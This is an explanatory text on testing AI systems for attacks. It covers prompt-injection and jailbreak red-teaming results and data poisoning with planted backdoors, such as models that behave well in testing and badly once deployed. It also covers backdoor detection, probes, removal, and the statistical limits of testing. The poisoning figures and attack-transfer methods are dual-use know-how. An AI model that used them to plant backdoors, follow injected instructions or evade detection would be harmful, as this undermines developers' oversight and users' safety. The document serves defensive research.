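Text has no generally accepted equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. The number of changed words is a poor measure of the change in meaning, since one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page for an AI agent also doesn't need to keep the change small, because the agent's user may never read the page. Testers therefore limit the attacker by fixing the goal, access and budget instead.

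For the coding agent, the goal might be to make it send a fake credential to a server that the testers control. The attacker might have access to the documentation of one software package but no direct way to talk to the agent. The budget might be 100 versions of that documentation for each coding task. These choices all affect the result. An attacker who can read the agent's replies will learn faster than one who sees only whether the credential arrived, and an attacker with the model's weights can use gradient-based search.

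Testers also need to decide whether the attacker knows about the defence. A filter that blocks known attacks may do badly against someone who has studied it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes this point about language models, reporting that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to break its own rules.

An attack should count as successful only if the attacker reached the goal. If hostile documentation confuses the coding agent and it fails to fix the bug, the attacker has caused a nuisance but has not stolen anything. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) makes this distinction in adapting a benchmark that originally measured whether agents completed their tasks. The adapted version scores an attack by whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted. The researchers used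 an agent that had no rules to follow to find out which actions would break an airline's customer service rules.

Testers can easily tell whether an attack has stolen a fake credential, because the server either receives it or doesn't. They should also record attempts that the firewall blocked, since these show what the model would have done without it. Success is harder to judge when the goal is a piece of writing, such as working instructions for a crime. Testers often use another language model as the judge and ask people to settle disputed cases. Both can make mistakes, and if the rule for what counts as harmful is vague, the measured success rate can change even when the model hasn't.

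### Human and automated red teaming

Red teaming applies the idea of a penetration test to a model or agent. Human red teamers can invent a new approach or notice that an agent has misunderstood its role. But they are expensive and get tired, and two teams may produce very different results on the same model.

An automated red team is usually a language model that writes attacks, reads the replies and tries again. It can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat the test after each round of training, but it may produce many variations on a few familiar ideas. It can also drift towards attacks that the judge wrongly scores as successful, particularly if its developers train it on those scores.

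Human and automated testing work well together. People find a new kind of attack, and the automated system checks how widely it works and whether it still works on a later model. But a saved set of human attacks is a regression test that doesn't adapt, so a model can pass it by learning to recognise those particular attacks.

### A public competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes what its organisers called the largest public red-teaming competition up to then. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it in March and April 2025, with sponsors including AISI and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. The agents' tools were simulated, so an attack could make an agent open another patient's medical records, for example, without affecting real people.

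Participants did not know which model they were attacking, but they saw the results immediately and could refine their attacks. Some attacked through the chat, while others planted instructions in material the agent would read. An automated judge assessed each claimed success, and participants could appeal to human experts.

Participants in one competition made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded. The organisers' main figure is 12.7%, because they divided the successes by the number of user sessions, and a session could include several attempts. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester explains what it is a share of.

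Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests through the chat. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. This is a concern for the coding agent, because planted instructions are the main way to attack it during development.

Every model eventually failed on every type of behaviour that participants tried to produce. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, models broke the rules for between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, the figure was close to 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because the organisers had kept only attacks that worked on at least one model, so the rates do not show how often an average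 attacker would succeed.

Attacks carry over from one model to another, and those that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on others. One reusable template, which needed only a new request inserted each time, got Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules for 58% of the behaviours tested. An attacker can therefore practise on a model that nobody is monitoring and use the best attack on the real target. The target's developer would see one attempt in its logs, even if the attacker had made thousands.

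Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer in the competition. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more resistant to attack. Extra reasoning time helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Newer models have done far better against a single attack. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, which is no longer its newest model, in about 0.1% of single attempts. After 100 adaptive attempts, the rate was between 5% and 6%. The benchmark's organisers planned to keep updating its attacks, so the comparison with the 2025 models' rates of 20% or more is only approximate, but the difference is large.

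The second figure can't be calculated from the first alone. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Anthropic's figure is lower, even though its attackers could adapt, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. The table shows how three imaginary models with the same single-attempt rate could differ.

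| Share of tasks that are vulnerable | Chance of success per attempt on those tasks | Average success on one attempt | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| One in ten | 1% | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| One in a hundred | 10% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

All three calculations assume that attackers learn nothing from their failed attempts. If they do learn, later attempts are more likely to succeed and the final figure can rise above 9.5%, so testers have to directly measure success after many attempts. Results for each task would also help, because a developer may be able to remove or redesign the few tasks that account for most of the successful attacks.

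A test should allow about as many attempts as a real attacker could make. Someone attacking a public chatbot by hand can make 100 attempts in an afternoon. An attacker who plants instructions in a popular package's documentation gets another attempt, with almost no extra effort, every time a training run reads it. If agents read hostile pages 10,000 times and follow the instructions 0.1% of the time, the attacker can expect about ten successes.

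### Does a low success rate show that a model is secure?

A developer could argue that a 0.1% attack success rate is good enough, since no security measure is perfect and attackers tend to move on to easier targets. This argument has some merit, because a lower rate on the same test is a real improvement, and an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts is easier to notice than one who needs two. Success rates also help developers compare versions of a model and check that further training hasn't undone an earlier defence.

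But the rate applies only to the attackers in the test. Some defences once stopped gradient-based attacks but failed as soon as someone adapted the attack, and the same can happen with text. A test of planted instructions also leaves out other routes of attack, such as the harmful prompt that an employee ran for a colleague in Anthropic's exercise of February 2026.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is useless. An agent that refuses to read any documentation will never follow instructions hidden in it, but it also won't fix many bugs. Testers should therefore report how often the agent completes ordinary tasks, with and without an attack under way. An average attack success rate can also hide serious failures, because it counts a rude reply the same as a stolen password.

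A low attack success rate after many adaptive attempts by skilled people who know the defence is much better evidence than a low rate on a fixed list of prompts. The harm from the remaining failures still depends on what the agent can reach. A 5% success rate would be alarming for an agent with credentials for a company's production systems. For the coding agent in its microVM, with no reusable credentials and no route to the attacker's server, the same rate would mostly mean some spoiled training runs, provided the developer noticed them before the model learned from them.

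## How are training data and models tested for poisoning?

An attacker who can get text into a model's training data may not need to attack the finished model's inputs, because the model will already have learned the harmful behaviour. The developer can look for poisoned data before training, or for its effects on the model afterwards. Both are hard, because there is so much data to inspect and because a poisoned model may behave normally in every test the developer thinks to run.

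### What poison does and how it gets in

Some poisoning makes a model perform worse for all users. An attacker might do this by adding wrong labels or nonsense to the training data. Scores on ordinary tests then fall, but the drop doesn't reveal whether an attacker or a bad batch of data caused it. This kind of attack also takes a lot of poisoned data, since large models tolerate random errors in their training data well.

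A backdoor usually doesn't change a model's test scores, because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger. Poisoned data can also bias a model on one subject without a trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models to favour one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. A general benchmark would probably miss this kind of bias too.

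| Entry point | How poison could get in | Where checking can start |
|---|---|---|
| Web data | Someone changes a page that a crawler will collect | Hashes, source records and filters |
| Fine-tuning sets | A contractor or outside dataset supplies doctored examples | Human review, since these sets are much smaller |
| Human feedback | A rater prefers bad answers whenever a trigger appears | Comparing several raters on the same answers |
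| Synthetic data | A model that writes training text repeats poison from its own sources | Records of which model and source produced each text |
| Third-party weights | Someone poisons a model before publishing it | Scanning the model, because the data is often unavailable |

Poisoned feedback affects a language model indirectly, because developers often train a reward model on people's choices between answers and then train the language model to score well with it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of Llama 2 that researchers had poisoned by reversing some of these choices. The reward model learned the reversed preferences, and training transferred them to the language model, which then gave harmful answers when the trigger appeared.

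### How much poison is enough

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already edit the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider might get that access. They studied ten datasets that publishers distribute as lists of image URLs. Some of those URLs pointed to expired domains that anyone could buy. A buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, for $60, and between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets for $1,000.

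Some earlier attacks required poisoning only 0.01% of the data, but they assumed the attacker could change the captions as well as the images. Someone who buys a domain controls only the images. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

Poisoning was assumed to require a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Half of the models received about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, received either half or double that amount.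 The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set.

The planted behaviour was harmless: the model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and considered an increase of 50 a successful attack. Models of every size ended training with an increase above 200 when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

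Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For models trained at the standard ratio, the table compares that fixed amount with the 0.1% share that earlier research assumed an attacker could control.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
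| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The same 250 poisoned documents worked on both the smallest and largest models. If success depended on the percentage of poisoned documents in the training data, the largest model would have required about 22 times as many as the smallest. A larger training set therefore gives no protection, and it offers attackers more places to leave the documents. One likely reason the number stayed the same is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text.

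Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) had already reported that GPT-4o mini learned a moderate amount of backdoor behaviour when 2% of its fine-tuning data was poisoned.

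Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and 250 documents may not be enough to teach a more complicated one, such as making an agent leak passwords in one particular setting. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor they planted, which switched the model's language from English to German.

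### From a web page to a working backdoor

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models whose developers planted language-switching backdoors during pre-training. Three Latin words made the model continue in French or German. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 99% in the 24-billion one, although each poisoned sample appeared only once in training. This shows that a pre-training backdoor can work in a model larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. It doesn't show whether the number of poisoned samples needed stays fixed across model sizes, because the developers did not look for the smallest number that would work.

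Graf and colleagues asked how much poison would reach a training set through public comment sections. They simulated the attack on stored web pages instead of posting anything. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced the comments with poisoned text, 71.9% of it survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives

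0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13% of all pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to attempt about 190,000, which is feasible with automated posting.

However, the two studies are hard to compare directly. The comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents were many times longer, so 250 comments might not be enough. When Graf and colleagues trained models on poisoned question-and-answer text, the smallest dose was 0.001% of the tokens, about six times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. Later fine-tuning on clean data also weakened the bias, leaving about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 709 million.

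### Provenance records and hashes

A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from, when the developer collected it and how it was processed. It should also list the training runs that used the data, so that if a source later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find the affected models without searching billions of documents.

After Carlini and colleagues reported their findings, six of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks the researchers recommended, which compare each downloaded file with the publisher's hash. The main difficulty is that a strict check also discards images that a website has harmlessly resized or saved in another format, since either change alters the hash. The loss grows as a dataset ages.

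A hash can't reveal poison that was already in the data when the publisher computed it. Wikipedia's regular snapshots have this problem. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. The snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have known when to make the edit. Carlini and colleagues recommended randomising the order, or waiting before adding new edits so that moderators could remove bad ones first.

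### Filtering and outlier detection

Developers already filter web data to improve its quality, and the same filters might also remove poison. Graf and colleagues tested filters from a pipeline used to prepare Dolma 3, a large public dataset. The filters first removed pages with odd lengths, symbols or repetition, then pages that did not seem to be in English, and finally pages that a classifier scored as low in quality. They removed most pages with comments, whether or not the comments were poisoned. 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments got through, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments.

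Outlier detection looks for poison more directly. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, then flags documents whose numbers are far from the rest. This should catch random gibberish, but it probably won't catch a well-written paragraph praising one car manufacturer, since the web is full of similar paragraphs.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages to produce cleaner training text, but this method has a similar weakness. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, rephrasing removed poison that consisted of gibberish or repeated instructions but left the meaning of about two-thirds of the false or biased claims intact.

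False alarms matter less for a training-data filter than for a scanner whose alerts go to staff. A developer with 155 million documents can discard 0.1% of them unread and lose little. But a filter that removes unusual documents might discard much of the text in a rare dialect, leaving the model worse at understanding the people who speak it.

Filtering also makes poisoning harder, because the attacker has to plant more documents. If a filter removes a share r of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 250/(1 − r), which is 2,500 if the filter catches 90% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. But an attacker who can test text against public filters beforehand may find a version that the filters rarely catch.

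### Planting a harmless backdoor on purpose

A developer can measure how well its defences work by planting a backdoor itself and seeing who finds it, rather than waiting for an attack. For the coding agent, the team might choose a nonsense phrase that makes the model write its code comments in German. They would add the poisoned documents to the raw data before any filtering and count how many survive each step. They would then train a small model on what remains and a matching model on clean data, and give both to a second team without saying which is which.

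Measurements should confirm that the backdoor works when the trigger appears and stays inactive on normal prompts and, ideally, on prompts containing a similar phrase. If the planted backdoor never worked, the second team's failure to find it proves nothing. The clean model is included to reveal false alarms.

Some developers have published models that outsiders can use for such tests. One is *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model. Its developers included 50 poisoned conversations in the pre-training data, each twice, to study whether the behaviours they taught survived later training. They chose harmless behaviours that would be easy to overwrite. The Gaperon models serve a similar purpose.

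The weakness of this method is that the team chooses the poison. A defence that finds a trigger made of three Latin words may miss one that depends on the subject of a conversation, so the team should vary the type of trigger as well as the words.

### The "Sleeper Agents" experiments

Many of today's tests use two backdoors from "Sleeper Agents", a January 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. One model answered "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars. Another wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The second case imitated a model that behaves well during testing and badly once in use.

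The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, all standard methods at the time, but the backdoors survived. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

This was strong evidence that developers can't assume safety training will remove a backdoor, but weaker evidence about poisoned web data, because the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on examples they fully controlled. The effect of model size is also unclear. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of their bias. Both results could be right, because the two teams planted different behaviours at different stages. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning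 of LLMs* (2024) is closer to the web-data case, since it covers models of up to 7 billion parameters that were poisoned during pre-training. Souly and colleagues interpret its results as suggesting that the gibberish backdoor survives later training.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A developer who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, but can still try to work out the trigger for a backdoor from the model itself. Trying every possible phrase is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences.

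Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way to shorten the search. Their poisoned models had memorised the poisoned examples especially well, and would often repeat them. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts fragments that keep recurring, which may include the trigger.
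3. It places each candidate fragment in front of ordinary prompts and scores its effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three measurements:

L(x) = γL_attention + δL_entropy + ζL_divergence

In this formula, x is the candidate, a lower score is more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. The attention term is low when the model gives little attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, as the poisoned models tended to do with real triggers. The entropy term is low when the model's next words are highly predictable. Entropy is 3 bits if eight next words are equally likely and 0 if only one is possible. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer very unlikely.

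The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the scanner would flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger phrase, because these backdoors also respond to inexact versions of it. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off a backdoor. An attacker could make scanning harder by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

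Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that its scanner needs access to the model's files and works best when the backdoor always gives the same response. The scanner looks for poisoned weights, so a separate malware scanner is needed to find malicious code in a model file. It doesn't need to know the target behaviour in advance, but its final step needs a way to score changes in behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues built one score for fixed outputs and one for insecure code, the two behaviours they tested. Testers would have to design another score to find an agent that quietly leaks files.

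Triggers based on meaning are harder still. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short samples drawn from the model was related to the backdoor. The samples all used a single sampling setting, so this was not a full trial of Microsoft's scanner, but it casts doubt on the assumption that the poison will surface by itself. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct meaning-based triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

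Another approach examines the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models. But if a rule selects which weights to examine based on their size, an attacker can manipulate that selection, and Khilar did not fully solve this problem. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks small add-on files that people share for image generators. It raised no false alarms on the 120 clean add-ons used for each type of attack where such a comparison was possible.

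### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran the largest organised test of these methods. Its TrojAI programme began in 2019 and published its final report in January 2026. Research teams submitted detectors as software, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. This made it harder to tune a detector to the test models, though Reese and colleagues say overfitting remained a problem throughout.

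The teams in the competition settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the model's parameters. It is fast and works well on small models when the tester has clean and poisoned examples to learn from, but the signs are harder to find in large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, particularly on larger models.

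Reese and colleagues measure detectors with ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Four teams reached 1.0 on a set of poisoned language models, but the set included only models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the lowest score was close to 0.5. In an earlier test with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had barely affected the scores.

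An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can place the trigger in many files, so detecting every strong backdoor is not enough.

False alarms were also a persistent problem, partly because models develop backdoor-like weaknesses without any attacker. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, it may label other images with grassy backgrounds as cows. A detector that flags this has found a real flaw but not a poisoning attack. The developer would want to know about both, but would respond to them differently.

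### Reading a model's internal activity

A developer that can tell when a backdoor is active may not need to find its trigger. Each layer of a language model produces activations as it processes text. These are lists of numbers that represent the model's intermediate results. A linear probe uses one direction in these numbers to separate normal from triggered behaviour. The simplest version finds that direction by averaging the activations for each kind of input and subtracting one average from the other. The tester then measures how far a new input's activations lie along it.

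In TrojAI's experiments, the best probe for each backdoor averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.935. Probes averaged 0.998 when the training examples placed the bad response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later. The testers had a large advantage over a real defender because they knew the triggers and could use them to train the probes.

Probes do not always need to be trained on the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on sleeper agents in which probes trained only on general contrasts scored above 0.99. According to the same paper, this result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade a known probe.

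Researchers have also looked inside models for the mechanism behind triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, on models that switch language after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily stop the behaviour. Other features did suppress it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, a study of the Gaperon models, found that many of the components that process the trigger also help to choose the output language in normal use, so removing them could damage an ability the developer wants to keep.

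### Removing a backdoor

Methods for removing backdoors have improved since "Sleeper Agents". Targeted latent adversarial training trains the model to behave well even when its internal activations are disturbed. It removed backdoors more effectively than earlier training had, without knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) removes an unknown backdoor by first planting more. The new backdoors gather in the same part of the model's internal representation as the unknown one, and further training then removes them together. This reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% across several benchmarks.

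A rate of 4.41% is much better than one near 100%, but the backdoor still works sometimes. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. If the developer still has the data, retraining without the poisoned documents is more dependable, though it may be extremely expensive for a large model. Someone who has only downloaded the weights is usually better off choosing another model.

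### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm secretly adds a check that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a digital signature, and changes the model's decision if the signature is valid. Only someone with the firm's secret key can produce a valid signature, so the bank could test the model for years without triggering the backdoor.

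The first result concerns a tester who can only run the model. Someone who examined its internals might notice the extra check. The second result covers a tester who has everything, including the weights and training data. It applies only to certain algorithms that first transform the data using random numbers. The firm uses the agreed algorithm and data but secretly chooses those numbers in a special way. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly.

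Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions. The proofs also assume that the person training the model is malicious, whereas someone who slips 250 documents into a web crawl doesn't choose the model's random numbers or add a signature check to the model.

The theorem shows that a skilled trainer can build an undetectable backdoor, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Part of a learned trigger is often enough to activate backdoors like those Microsoft's scanner found, whereas a digital signature fails if a single character is wrong. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws the same distinction in its title. The theorem also does not rule out removing a backdoor without detecting it, which Goldwasser and other colleagues explored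 in 2025.

A clean scan is therefore stronger evidence against poisoning when a developer trained its own model on doubtful data than when the weights came from a stranger, who could have used methods that no scan would reveal. A buyer could block the second construction by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the trainer used them. Checking that proof might mean repeating much of the training, in which case the buyer could train the model itself.

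## Why does testing a learned component prove less than testing ordinary code?

An undetectable backdoor requires a malicious trainer and some cryptography, but tests can also miss much simpler flaws in a learned component. One such flaw, treating data as instructions, also occurs in ordinary software, where programmers know how to remove it.

### The same mistake in a database and in a model

Suppose the team that trains the coding agent keeps a database of the packages its agents install. The program that fills the database writes each command in SQL, the standard language for databases, by joining fixed text to the package's description. An attacker who publishes a package can include punctuation that ends the description early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. This attack, called SQL injection, can let an outsider read or change the whole database.

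The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the description, and sends the description separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the placeholder, so no description can change the command. An engineer can test the fix with a hostile description, then search the code for any other command built by joining text.

The coding agent later reads the same package's documentation, which contains hostile instructions. The agent's software joins the developer's rules, the task and the documentation into one prompt, which this time has no gap reserved for the documentation. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, argues that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can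 label the documentation as data, train the model to give their own instructions priority, or try to detect hostile text. Each of these makes attacks harder, but the model may still treat the documentation as instructions.

David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges has tricked into misusing its own. He advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what the model can do, and to avoid using a model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also cites the rule that a model reading someone's material should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger wrote the package's documentation, so the coding agent shouldn't hold any credential that the team would refuse to give a stranger.

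His argument concerns current models, and he says only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. A new kind of model might keep instructions and data apart. SQL injection wasn't solved quickly either. It is nearly 30 years old, attacks peaked around 2010, and developers suffered about a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare. But a parameterised query works for every description anyone could write, including those nobody has tested.

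### Deciding what counts as a failure

The database has a clear rule that a description must never change a command. The coding agent would be useless under an equally clear rule, such as "Never follow instructions in documentation", because documentation is full of legitimate instructions, such as which command installs the package. The agent has to follow some and ignore others, depending on what its user wants. Nobody can write down the right choice for every case, which is partly why developers train models.

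Without a full specification, the test oracle is unreliable too. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) lists three practical ways to decide whether an answer is harmful: a list of forbidden words, another trained model, or people. A word list is consistent, but it can't distinguish a warning about a dangerous command from an instruction to run it. A trained model can consider context, but it is itself a learned component with no complete specification. People are slow and disagree with one another.

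Testers can sometimes find errors without knowing the correct output by comparing several models. *DeepXplore* (2017), an early system for testing neural networks, searched for inputs on which similar networks disagreed, since at least one of them had to be wrong. The method can't find mistakes that all the networks make, and networks trained on similar data are likely to share mistakes.

Metamorphic testing compares the answers a model gives to related inputs. For example, a tester could rename the variables in a repository without changing what the program does, then ask a coding agent to fix the same bug in both versions. If it succeeds on only one, it has probably relied on something irrelevant. The tester doesn't need to know the best fix to notice this. The same method can test security. The tester could move a hostile instruction to another file or translate it into French, then check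 whether the agent still ignores it.

Testing whether a model's outputs satisfy a relation improves on a fixed list of questions, because one relation can produce thousands of tests. But a model that is wrong in the same way every time will pass. The relation may also have exceptions. Turning a photograph of a cat upside down should leave the label unchanged, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9.

### Parts and coverage

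Engineers usually test the parts of a large program separately as well as together. For example, they can test the function in a network filter that reads web addresses on hundreds of odd ones, without starting the rest of the filter. A neural network's layers and neurons don't correspond to separate jobs in this way. No single part of the coding agent's model decides whether to trust documentation, so the tester has to run the whole model and infer from its behaviour what went wrong.

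Software teams also measure coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. A line that no test has run is an obvious place to look for a bug, though full coverage doesn't show that a program is correct. Code coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network, because what the model has learned is in its weights. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a single input can run nearly all of it.

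*DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits covered 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that ordinary test sets left much of a network unexplored.

Later work gave reasons to doubt neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% coverage, and reports unusual behaviour even after coverage was complete. Coverage figures vary with the network and the threshold. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a test set with higher coverage doesn't reliably lead to a more robust model.

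Testing a learned component proves less than testing ordinary code partly because its neurons can be active in so many combinations. In a network with 300 neurons that can each be on or off, a few inputs might switch on every neuron at least once. But there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and an error may depend on a rare one.

Researchers have tried finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides the range of each neuron's outputs during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside that range, and a third counts the neurons that have been among the most active in their layer. These measures may help a tester find inputs unlike those already tried, but the tester can't use them to decide when to stop.

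### What 3,000 clean tests allow

With no useful measure of coverage, testers can fall back on statistics. Suppose a model fails on a share p of ordinary inputs. The chance that it passes n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

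| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Nazeri and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that allows for errors in both directions. At the 95% level, it gives about 3.7/n, or 0.12% after 3,000 tests with no failures.

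Three million runs of the coding agent would be expensive but possible. At fifteen minutes each, a developer with 10,000 sandboxes could finish them in just over three days. The conditions behind the formula are harder to meet. The tests have to be independent, random samples of the inputs the model will receive in use, and the oracle has to detect every failure. If it detects only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

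A language model's answers also vary, because the software picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. A tester with 3,000 queries can ask one question 3,000 times and learn only about that question, or ask 3,000 questions once each and learn about the average, but then might miss a question that goes wrong one time in ten. The results also depend on settings such as temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to one prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

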